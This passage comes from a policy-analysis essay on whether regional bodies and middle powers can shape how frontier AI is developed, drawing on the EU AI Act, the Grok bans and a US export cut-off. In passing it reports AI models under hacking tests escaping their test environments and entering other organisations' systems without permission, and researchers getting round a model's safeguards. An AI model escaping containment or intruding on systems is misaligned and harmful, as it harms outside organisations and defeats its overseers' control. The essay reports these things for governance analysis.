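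If the law that requires retraining were instead a guide, with no legal cost for ignoring it, the developer's total cost of ignoring it would fall from $120 million to $20 million, and the developer would ignore it. It would retrain only if it expected to lose more than $60 million by refusing. The $400 million would no longer matter, because the developer could ignore the guide and keep selling. A large market gives a government leverage only if someone can credibly threaten to close it, or if the buyers in it act on the guide themselves.

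A guide that recommends only tests in the region's languages has more effect. The tests cost $3 million and don't delay the release, so the developer runs them to keep its $20 million. It tests its one main model before release, which counts as a change in development. But if only a few banks and hospitals ask about the tests and the developer stands to lose $1 million, it will ignore this guide too. And if the tests reveal a serious problem, the guide gives the developer no further reason to pay for retraining.

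### Motives other than a fine

Concern for their reputation could give companies a reason to follow a nonbinding guide. Bradford observes in the 2021 interview that some companies could sell different versions of their products in different markets but keep one standard to protect a global brand, because they can't risk suggesting that some customers matter less than Europeans do. Siegmann and Anderljung add that technology workers sometimes protest against their employers' conduct, and that critics attacked Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.

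This kind of criticism works best when a company already gives some customers a better product than others. If Europeans had a safer model than Kenyans, Kenyans could reasonably ask why. A regional guide can't rely on the same complaint when it recommends something no customer has yet. Language is a partial exception, because a model that refuses a question about a poison in English but answers it in Khmer already treats two groups of users differently. A guide that drew attention to this could embarrass the developer even if the guide had no legal force.

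The EU's Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online was voluntary, but according to Siegmann and Anderljung, Google, Facebook and other large companies applied it worldwide. They suggest that this is easier in a market with a few big firms, since all of them can adopt the same policy and none falls behind its competitors. This could also apply to frontier AI, since only a few companies train frontier models.

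The hate-speech code is weaker evidence for regional AI guides than it first appears. The EU could have passed a law if the companies had refused, and it later passed the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content on large platforms. ASEAN has no comparable law to turn to if companies refuse. The code also concerned which posts companies remove, and they can change that without rebuilding their products. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that without enforcement, companies could ignore even binding EU rules inside the EU.

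### The AI Act since 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung analyzed the draft AI Act that the European Commission published in 2021. Most of its duties applied to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in medical devices or hiring. They thought a de facto effect was likely for some of these, especially medical devices, whose makers tend to sell one product worldwide, but less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are mostly national. Such an effect might also occur for general-purpose models if lawmakers extended the Act to them and compliance required changes early in training. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the same summer, predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

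The main prediction about high-risk systems can't be checked yet because the EU postponed the rules for them in July 2026, when it adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to European industry's fear of losing investment, and reports that Germany wanted exemptions for industrial AI. The EU's preference for strict rules, the third of Bradford's conditions, can evidently change.

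Lawmakers extended the Act to general-purpose models, and those duties have applied since August 2025. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers of the models trained with the most computing power have to evaluate them, document the results and report serious incidents (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). These duties apply to the model itself, so a developer with one main model would find it hard to limit the work to Europe. If the Brussels effect reaches frontier development at all, it should do so through these duties.

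The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. These include the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026), or $600 million for the developer in the example.

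These powers may soon face their first serious test, as the Commission reportedly plans to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026. The Chinese business outlet Yicai explains the background in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) ("Two American AI companies face formal EU investigation"). During the summer, both companies disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The AI Office asked for more information in October, and in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

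These incidents happened during development, while the companies were testing models. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers development, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If it doesn't, even a binding law with large fines will leave out some of what a developer does before release. A voluntary guide could cover such tests without any dispute over jurisdiction, but a developer would pay no fine for ignoring it.

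The de jure effect has been modest so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed two AI laws resembling the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* predicts that the Act will have less influence than the EU's data protection law did because governments now have more regulatory models to choose from. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, gives another reason, which is that countries want their own AI models, trained on their own languages and cultures. The same desire is a theme of the African Union's strategy.

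### Companies that cite the Act

A Thomson Reuters Foundation study seems to show a stronger de facto effect. It collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* reports that 35% of these non-EU companies were American, the largest share of any country.

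Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those frameworks cited the Act, so about 205 companies cited it. The 47% of these that were outside the EU come to about 96 companies, roughly 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of them were American.

A company with headquarters outside the EU may still have to obey the Act. Hajdari first writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. An American software company with customers in Germany may therefore cite the Act only because it has to comply. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this extraterritorial reach as a separate kind of Brussels effect. The company would show the de facto effect that matters here if it also followed the Act for customers in Brazil, where EU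 law doesn't require it to.

Citations of the Act are also self-reported. The foundation's data come from public disclosures and survey responses, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. In the same data, 72% of companies carried out no assessments of AI's impact, as Thomson Reuters reports, and only 12.4% had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Companies that cite the Act tend to have better board oversight and a clearer AI plan, but a company careful enough to cite a foreign law may well have had these already.

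Most importantly for frontier development, the sample covers eleven sectors, and very few companies in any sector train frontier models. A bank that mentions the Act in its policy on buying chatbots has changed a document about deployment. Even if OpenAI cited the Act, that wouldn't show that it had trained or tested a model differently.

Companies can also respond to a rule by changing only their European products. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an optimistic opinion article about the Act, acknowledges that some American firms did this under earlier EU rules. If a company cites a rule in a global policy document, the citation doesn't show whether the company changed its products everywhere or only in Europe.

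### ASEAN, the African Union and the OAS under the five conditions

Developers care about how much a market's people and employers spend. ASEAN and the African Union each have more people than the EU, which has about 450 million consumers, but on average those people and their employers spend far less than Europeans. The two blocs' markets are also less unified than the EU's. A company that loses access to Vietnam can still sell in Thailand, so it weighs each country's rules against its profit in that country alone. The OAS includes the enormous US market, but an OAS declaration doesn't give Brazil or Mexico any control over access to it.

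Regulatory capacity is a bigger problem. Bradford wrote in 2014 that fast-growing Asian economies would need time to build the experience and institutions to enforce their rules. This is less true now that Singapore has plenty of AI expertise, but all three organisations still lack the authority to punish an AI company. ASEAN also still works by consensus, whereas the EU has moved from unanimous decisions towards qualified majority voting, which lets a large enough majority outvote the rest. Bradford attributes part of the EU's growing capacity to that change.

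The texts aren't strict enough either, since none of them includes a specific test that frontier developers don't already run. Bradford expects wealthier countries to prefer stricter rules because they can better afford to protect consumers at the expense of company profits.

The remaining two conditions depend less on the institution. People in Jakarta, Lagos and Lima, like people in Paris, are unlikely to emigrate because of a chatbot rule. Data centres are easier to move, so a rule that applied only to models trained in Malaysia might lead developers to train elsewhere. A rule that applied to models offered to people in Malaysia would avoid this problem.

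Developers can limit some requested changes to one country more easily than others. A label on AI-generated images is easy to add in a single country. Safer behaviour in Swahili may require changes in training, and once a developer has made them, it has little reason to keep a worse model for everyone else. A nonbinding guide can focus on changes of the second kind as easily as an EU law can.

Bradford argues that the Brussels effect requires all five conditions, so a regional guide that meets only two does not produce a weaker version of it by the same mechanism. Such a guide can make it cheaper for a developer to respond globally than regionally, but the developer still needs some other reason to respond at all.

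### The Code of Practice as the hard case

Most leading American developers have nevertheless signed one voluntary text, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were on the early list.

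The Code looks like a counterexample to the claim that soft law can't influence frontier developers. No company has to sign it, and it is far more specific than ASEAN's guide. Signatories whose models are trained with the most compute commit to a written safety framework, evaluations before release, reports on each model and deadlines for reporting incidents.

A developer that refuses to sign the EU's Code of Practice still has to obey the AI Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta didn't sign. Wharton's description of the Code as "quasi-mandatory" seems about right.

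Suppose that following the Code costs a developer $10 million a year, and proving compliance with the Act another way costs $15 million. The developer signs to save $5 million, so we can't infer from its signature whether it would have spent the $10 million without the Act. If following ASEAN's guide also cost $10 million, a company could usually choose to spend nothing instead.

The Code shows that a voluntary text can be useful when it is backed by a law. The Act sets general duties, and the Code turns them into procedures that a company can carry out and an official can check. A regional guide could do the same if a member state first passed a law for it to explain, but it would then no longer be soft law working alone.

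The signatures also don't show how much the Code has changed development, since the large developers were already testing their models. Better evidence would be a signatory that followed the Code for a model it had no plans to offer in Europe. The Act's duties wouldn't apply to that model, so the company would need another reason for following it, such as its reputation or the convenience of a single procedure.

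The Code may also make it easier for developers to comply with requests from other regions. Christoph argues that developers will reuse their EU paperwork elsewhere if regulators agree on what an evaluation report must contain, and that this is most likely in countries that import AI. Most members of ASEAN and the African Union import it. If ASEAN asked developers to share the evaluation summaries they had already prepared for Brussels, complying would take almost no extra work, and even a slight concern for goodwill might be enough to persuade them. Those evaluations would be a result of the EU's rules, but if a developer also tested its model in Khmer at ASEAN's request and added the results to the same report, that test would be a result of ASEAN's influence.

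## Whether access to markets gives middle powers leverage over developers

A government can allow people in its territory to use a model only if the developer first meets a condition, such as filtering certain answers or testing the model in the national language. Deployment leverage is the influence a government gains by setting such conditions.

A country's threat to block a service depends on national law, so this leverage does not come from soft law. A nonbinding regional agreement can, however, set the condition that a developer must meet to avoid being blocked.

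### What makes a threat credible

A threat to close a market is credible if three conditions hold:

1. The developer loses more by refusing than by complying.
2. The government can bear the loss of the model.
3. The government has the legal power to act, for example by blocking the service or withholding a licence.

This example uses invented annual figures. A developer earns $50 million in profit in one country, where its model sometimes gives dangerous chemical instructions in the local language. A filter for accounts in that country would cost the developer $5 million, and retraining the main model would cost $60 million. The government values the harm at $40 million. Blocking the model would end the harm, but banks, hospitals and other users would lose $200 million because no alternative works nearly as well.

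The developer has little reason to believe the threat. Blocking would leave the country $160 million worse off, so the government would probably back down, and the developer can refuse even the $5 million filter. If it did believe the threat, it would pay for the filter to avoid losing $50 million, but it still wouldn't retrain, because that would cost it $60 million.

Now suppose a free model appears that is nearly as good and doesn't have the fault. Blocking the first model would then cost users only $30 million, less than the harm it would end, so the threat to block it becomes credible. But some customers have already switched to the free model, so the developer now earns only $20 million in the country. It will pay for the filter, but it has even less reason to retrain.

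| $ million a year | No good substitute | Free substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit in the country | 50 | 20 |
| Users' loss if the government blocks the model | 200 | 30 |
| Harm that blocking would end | 40 | 40 |
| Is the threat credible? | No | Yes |
| Does the developer add a $5 million filter? | No | Yes |
| Does it retrain for $60 million? | No | No |

Real governments and developers don't always weigh costs this way. A minister might block a model to satisfy angry voters or to make later threats credible. A developer might refuse a request it could easily meet because it expects forty other governments to make their own. Several countries acting together could also threaten more profit than retraining would cost. But a single government that only wants to stop the harm at home will usually get the filter rather than retraining, if it gets anything.

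### Many users and less revenue

*Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, puts ChatGPT at more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and Google's Gemini app at more than 1 billion monthly users. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least roughly two-thirds of ChatGPT's users must live elsewhere.

Revenue is a better guide to what a developer would lose. Anthropic has published the most detail about its revenue because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (Eastmoney, 2026) reports that about a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. That is about $1.5 billion from Europe, Japan, India, Canada and all other foreign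 markets combined.

Anthropic has not published a breakdown of its revenue by country. Its prospectus contains no specific disclosure about operations or customers in India, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), so Indian officials would have to guess how much the Indian market is worth to the company.

Suppose one middle power accounts for a tenth of Anthropic's foreign revenue, a large share for most countries, and foreign customers still bring in a third of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $17 billion, that country would have brought in about $570 million, or 3%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown by almost ten times that amount since the second quarter, so the company could easily survive the loss. But it would still rather pay for a filter or a round of tests than give up $570 million.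 Even a country that brought in a hundredth as much would provide nearly $6 million a quarter, enough to pay for some tests.

The first condition is therefore easy to meet for small requests and hard to meet for expensive ones. Whether it is met also depends on who the users are. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. That averages $2.2 million per large customer and about $230 per smaller one. A country with a few hundred large corporate customers could therefore matter more to Anthropic than one with a million individual subscribers.

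Free users bring in even less revenue, although OpenAI has begun testing advertisements for them, and they still use the developer's computing power. Leicht warns in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that developers may find it unprofitable to offer their full range of products in a country without a profitable industry that uses AI, especially if they have to pay for regulatory compliance or local adaptation. If the government of such a country demands a safer product, it might get a worse one instead.

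Middle powers could try to gain leverage by using more AI. Forethought, a research group, argues that the more they use frontier models, the more it costs AI companies to cut them off. This seems right, but heavier use also raises a country's own losses if its government blocks a developer. In the example above, doubling the country's use might raise the developer's profit to $100 million and the country's loss from a block to $400 million. The developer would have more to lose from a block, but even less reason to believe the government would impose one.

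### Contracts, data centres and minerals

A government that buys AI for its own offices can set conditions in the contract without passing a new statute, and if talks fail, citizens and companies keep their access. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others make binding commitments to buy from one another, which would give their AI suppliers reliable customers. Chatham House recommends common purchasing standards, partly so that countries can bargain with AI providers together.

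A single ministry's spending would be small, though. At Anthropic's list price of $20 a month, 10,000 seats cost $2.4 million a year before usage charges. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. If any customer can get a model retrained by asking, it is more likely to be one of those five than a ministry.

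Even a very large buyer can fail to get what it wants from a developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted a version of Anthropic's model without the safeguards that prevent its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. This is only partial evidence about what ASEAN's members could obtain, because a company would probably resist a request for more testing less fiercely than one to drop safeguards it considers essential.

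Sites and electricity are more promising sources of leverage, because developers are short of computing power and need land and electricity to add more. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, mostly for computing. According to Sacra, the company blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. But much of Anthropic's capacity comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the host government may be negotiating with a cloud company that has no say over how Claude is trained. US chip export rules could also limit where anyone builds, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus.

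Mineral exports affect developers less directly. A mining country sells to refiners and manufacturers, and an export ban would affect many of them before it reached OpenAI. A ban would probably also cause a dispute with the United States, which leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models. A few countries hold stronger positions further along the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which Chatham House describes as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Brookings thinks countries with such positions shouldn't use them to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

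Governments have so far used these assets mostly to gain access to AI. The United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and to get access to advanced models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should negotiate long-term national agreements with developers to protect themselves against rising prices, rationed supply and a complete cut-off. These are sensible goals, but none of them changes how a model is trained or tested. A government that has already traded its land and electricity for guaranteed access has less to offer developers in exchange for safety testing.

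Some middle powers have also invested in the developers. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, took part. This gives Singapore a share in the profits but little control. IANS reports that a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can generally elect and remove a majority of its board.

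### The restrictions on Grok

In January 2026, three ASEAN members used access to their markets as leverage against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Dataconomy cites analyses by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in late December and January.

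Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so within a day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

All three governments relied on existing laws. Indonesia and Malaysia have strict rules against online pornography, and Indonesia had used its 2008 Pornography Act against both foreign and Indonesian creators on OnlyFans, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Philippines treated the undressing feature as a cybercrime involving the sexual abuse of children. Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* adds that the three governments had blocked websites before, for example over pornography and gambling, so they had the legal and technical means to act within days. They said they would restore access once xAI and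 X complied with national law and strengthened their safeguards.

xAI first answered Fortune's questions about the bans with an email that read only "Legacy Media Lies". Its response to governments was more cooperative. On 21 January the Philippine cybercrime centre said that the company had promised to modify Grok specifically for the Philippines, and to remove the image-manipulation features that allowed deepfakes, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* (2026). A Philippine official quoted in Newswav's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* said the changes would include the "total exclusion of pornographic content".

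Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their bans on Grok on 23 January, according to Dataconomy. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reported that Indonesia restored access conditionally after X committed in writing to concrete steps against misuse. The date of Indonesia's decision is less certain. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that all three countries had restored access by 26 January, whereas Marketing-Interactive put Indonesia's decision in the week after Malaysia's. Indonesia's ministry said it would keep checking whether the steps worked and would block Grok again if it found violations.

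The bans very probably caused the Philippine changes, since xAI made that promise to the government that had just blocked it. Its wider changes are harder to attribute to the bans. X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January, the day before the first block. It limited image editing the following week, after Indonesia and Malaysia had acted, but by then Britain was investigating Grok and the company faced criticism worldwide.

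There is also no sign that the bans changed how xAI trains its models. The Philippines asked xAI to remove features, and a company can switch off image editing without changing the underlying model. Under the three tests of influence, xAI's conduct changed, partly because of the bans, but the change was in deployment.

No ASEAN text seems to have played a part. The three governments cited national law and acted one after another. The Lowy Institute says ASEAN members could next develop common principles on sexual deepfakes, perhaps building on an existing regional declaration on protecting children from online abuse. It also warns that separate national bans could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. Three similar decisions within a week could come from neighbours watching one another equally as well as from the "increasingly coordinated" regional stance that Marketing-Interactive describes.

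The circumstances were also unusually favourable to the governments. xAI could easily remove the features. Blocking Grok caused little disruption in Indonesia, since people had other chatbots and few hospitals or banks could have depended on this one. The harm was obvious to voters, and the laws were already in force. A government that wanted a developer to test whether its best model could help someone make biological weapons would have none of these advantages, except perhaps a law already in force.

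### The cut-off of Fable and Mythos

The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows what a government can do when the developer is in its own territory. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Earlier that month, according to Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Events then moved quickly:

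- On 9 June Anthropic released both models.
- On 12 June, at 5:21 in the afternoon, it received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for everyone that day.
- On 26 June the US government approved access to Mythos for a set of American organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Fable became available again worldwide, while Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos access for its foreign partners.

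The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities.

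To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing before release, dedicated staff, and computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

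The classifier changed the safeguards around a finished model for users everywhere, so it was a change in deployment. Anthropic's promise of earlier government testing affects development. The company had already worked with US agencies on such tests for nearly two years, but it agreed to expand them. In eighteen days, the US government got a worldwide change in safeguards and at least some additional influence over testing before release.

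Indonesia could block Grok only within its own borders, while the United States could keep Fable out of every other country. Anthropic had no way to keep selling abroad while it disputed the order. The order also affected companies that used Fable without visiting Anthropic's website. For example, a bank in Jakarta that had built Fable into its software would have lost access overnight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said firms might need controls on any internal tool or automated system that sends data to a restricted model.

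US allies complained loudly about the order. French and Dutch politicians called for AI sovereignty (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*), and *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that allied governments saw an urgent need for their own capabilities. Brookings argued that the order had undermined the US government's own programme to export American AI. The order therefore harmed US interests, which could make a second cut-off less likely. But Anthropic and Lutnick both describe a settlement between the company and the US government, and neither credits foreign governments with a role in it.

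The episode weakens foreign buyers because a government that has just lost access will be reluctant to risk losing it again over a safety test. It may also strengthen them by giving them more reason to find a substitute, since a good substitute would make their own threats more believable.

### What open-weight models change

The most likely substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The strongest are Chinese. Sacra describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as evidence that Chinese companies now compete on large-scale reasoning as well as price. American firms host it on servers in the United States, so a customer can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. A hospital in Manila could similarly use a copy hosted in or near the Philippines.

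An open-weight model makes it easier for a government to do without Claude or ChatGPT, which made the threat credible in the bargaining example. The government can also adapt the model itself, which Chatham House sees as an opportunity for countries whose languages have little data online. If Cambodia wants a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions in Khmer, modifying an open model may be easier than persuading OpenAI to provide one. This might make Cambodians safer without changing frontier development.

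The same models reduce how much business a closed developer would lose if it were shut out of a market, because some customers have already left for a cheaper product. The developer also knows others will follow if compliance makes its product slower or more expensive. A safety requirement that applies only to Claude could push users towards a model with weaker safeguards.

A government has very little deployment leverage over the developer of an open-weight model. The developer earns little or nothing when a company in Lagos downloads the model, so a Nigerian ban would hardly hurt it. Nigeria could regulate the local companies that host the model, but it can't make a developer such as Moonshot AI fix copies that people already have. A related problem arose in the June dispute, when withdrawing Fable did not remove the ability to find the vulnerabilities because Kimi K2.7 could find the same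 ones.

A government also can't count on a supply of good open models. Leicht points out that Chinese companies might stop releasing their best work once other countries depend on it, and that large models need a lot of computing power to run even when the download is free. A government without data centres could download Kimi K3 and still be unable to run it for its civil service. It might have to rent computers from an American cloud company, which the US government could then pressure.

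### The Carnegie scenarios

Winter-Levy sorts the possible futures for middle powers by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", which is how far the best systems are ahead of open models and other low-cost substitutes. These two variables produce four worlds, called "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World". The paper is mainly about how countries can prosper and keep their access, but the same variables also help show when a buyer can make demands.

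In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and one company or a small group leads by a wide margin, with systems that others can't easily copy. The United States is able and motivated to restrict access to those systems. Buyers have almost no leverage, because their economies would suffer badly without the best models, while developers with limited computing power could sell it to other customers. A country with a supply-chain position like ASML's might still be able to bargain. Winter-Levy recommends finding such positions early because they are useful in almost every future, and most useful in the dangerous ones.

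If the gap is large and progress is slow, a government still loses a lot by blocking the best model, but it has more time. A request to test for a particular hazard stays relevant for several years, and a ministry can write it into a long contract. The developer can't rely on next year's model to bring in new customers, so it may care more about keeping the ones it has. In this case, I would expect easy requests to succeed and demanding ones to fail.

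A small gap between developers' models gives buyers more choice. When progress is fast, a government can do without one developer's new model for a few months because a competitor will soon match it, and the first developer loses some of the short period in which it can charge extra. But fast progress also means that officials may still be drafting a requirement for one generation of models when the next arrives.

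Buyers have the most leverage when cheap models are nearly as capable as frontier ones and progress is slow. They lose little by switching suppliers, so developers have to compete for them, perhaps by offering the tests they ask for. But the cheap models would then also be nearly as dangerous as the frontier ones. Persuading OpenAI or Google to test more carefully would address only part of the risk, and many of the remaining models would come from developers that a ban barely affects.

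Late 2026 shows signs of more than one of these worlds. Frontier models are improving quickly, and the June order gave a glimpse of the restrictions Winter-Levy expects in Chokepoint World. But cheap Chinese models keep the gap with frontier models small for much ordinary work. A ministry that needs a chatbot to answer pension questions can already choose among several suppliers and set conditions. If it needs the strongest available model to defend the electricity grid against hackers, it may have to accept whatever terms the developer and the US government offer.

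## Whether governments that decide by consensus can make and keep strong demands

Stronger demands in the regional texts would give developers more to respond to. But the members would first have to agree on those demands, and then keep to them when a developer or the US government offered some members an incentive to drop them.

### How consensus lowers a demand

In this invented example, eleven governments are drafting a guide on how many hazards a developer should test each model for before release. Each prefers a different whole number, from 2 to 12. Governments at the low end may worry that developers will launch late in their countries or build data centres elsewhere. Each government prefers numbers closer to its own, and objects to a proposed number only if it would rather have no guide, which counts as zero tests.

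The government that wants two tests will accept up to four, because four is no further from two than zero is. All the others would accept five, but under consensus that government's objection limits the guide to four. By majority vote, the eleven governments would settle on seven, because at least six of them prefer seven to any other number.

The government that wants twelve tests can't raise the number in the same way. It could threaten to block a guide with only four, but if it did block the guide, it would get no tests.

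The other governments could pay the least demanding one to accept more tests. Suppose each test beyond four costs that government $3 million a year in lost investment. Raising the guide to six tests would then require paying it $6 million a year, perhaps as funding for a national testing team. Raising it to eight would require $18 million a year, with $12 million going to that government and $6 million to the one that wanted three tests, which would accept up to six without payment.

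They could also let the least demanding government opt out, so that the other ten could agree on six. The ASEAN Charter has such a formula for economic commitments, "ASEAN Minus X", although members need a consensus to use it. An opt-out does little harm if developers respond by testing their one main model, since users in the eleventh country get the tested model too. It does more harm if the country that opts out is the region's largest market.

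The guide could instead start with four tests and rise to six after three years. The least demanding government might agree if its problem is a shortage of specialists, since it could train some in the meantime. If it objects because a developer has promised it a data centre, three years probably won't change its mind.

| Arrangement | Tests in the guide | Governments taking part | Tests beyond the five that developers already run |
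|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Consensus | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Consensus with a $6 million side payment | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Consensus with one opt-out | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Consensus with phased duties | 4, then 6 | 11 | 0, then 1 |

In real negotiations, a government that dislikes a draft may keep quiet because it doesn't want to be the only one objecting, and the number could then rise above four. To get a bigger payment, a government may also exaggerate its reluctance. Diplomats also rarely haggle over a number and are more likely to change "test for" to "consider testing for", which keeps every hazard on the list but lets the developer do much less.

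### High compliance with a shallow agreement

The table's last column assumes that developers already test for the first five hazards on the list. With four developers, a guide that lists four hazards gets full compliance, but no developer does anything new. If the guide lists six hazards and three developers add the sixth test, compliance falls from 100% to 75%, but three companies have changed what they do.

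George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with treaties so well because the treaties are shallow, meaning that they require little change from what states would have done without them. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little because states mostly keep their agreements. They also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a state that has to give up more also gains more by cheating.

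The objection applies to ASEAN's advice on testing, because the large developers were already doing what it advised. We would learn more about ASEAN's influence if it asked for something no developer was already doing and most of them then did it.

Supporters of soft law reasonably answer that a shallow text may be the only one available and can lead to a deeper one. Soft law is quick. ASEAN extended its guide to generative AI the year after endorsing it, whereas the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses will not apply until more than six years after the European Commission proposed them. Reluctant governments are also more willing to join because they give up little sovereignty, and they may accept stricter wording for the same reason. In the example, the least demanding government might accept six tests instead of four if the guide is nonbinding, because it can ignore the guide later.

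But that government accepts six tests because it may never act on them. Its signature helps only if someone else uses the text, for example if a bank copies the tests into a contract.

Tightening the text later faces a similar problem, because an amendment needs a new consensus. The government that objected to five tests this year can object again next year, so something usually has to change its mind first. ASEAN's 2025 expansion covered a new kind of AI but didn't add an exact test that a developer could fail.

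A crisis might lead governments to accept stronger demands. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" for now, and that states and companies should prepare to coordinate after an AI-driven crisis. If a model helped someone poison a city's water supply, governments that had resisted a sixth test might accept ten, and officials with a draft ready could act within weeks. This is a good argument for writing shallow agreements now, although it depends on a crisis happening, and governments might respond with national laws instead.

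### What a government gains by breaking ranks

A government can stop backing the shared demands in a nonbinding guide without withdrawing from it. A ministry can leave the guide's tests out of its next contract or tell a developer that it won't insist on them.

In a hypothetical case, ten governments agree to buy AI only from developers that fix a dangerous fault in their main models. A developer will fix the fault if at least eight of the governments keep to the agreement. The repaired model is worth $30 million to each country, and keeping to the agreement costs each government $5 million in delayed projects. The developer offers $50 million in investment and early access to any government that drops the demand.

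If everyone holds firm, each government gains $25 million. A government that leaves while the other nine hold firm gains $80 million, because it collects the developer's $50 million and its citizens still get the repaired model. If its departure makes the demand fail, it still gains $50 million. Every government therefore does better by leaving, and the developer needs only three of them to leave. The offer may cost the developer much less than $50 million per country, since it has to build data centres somewhere.

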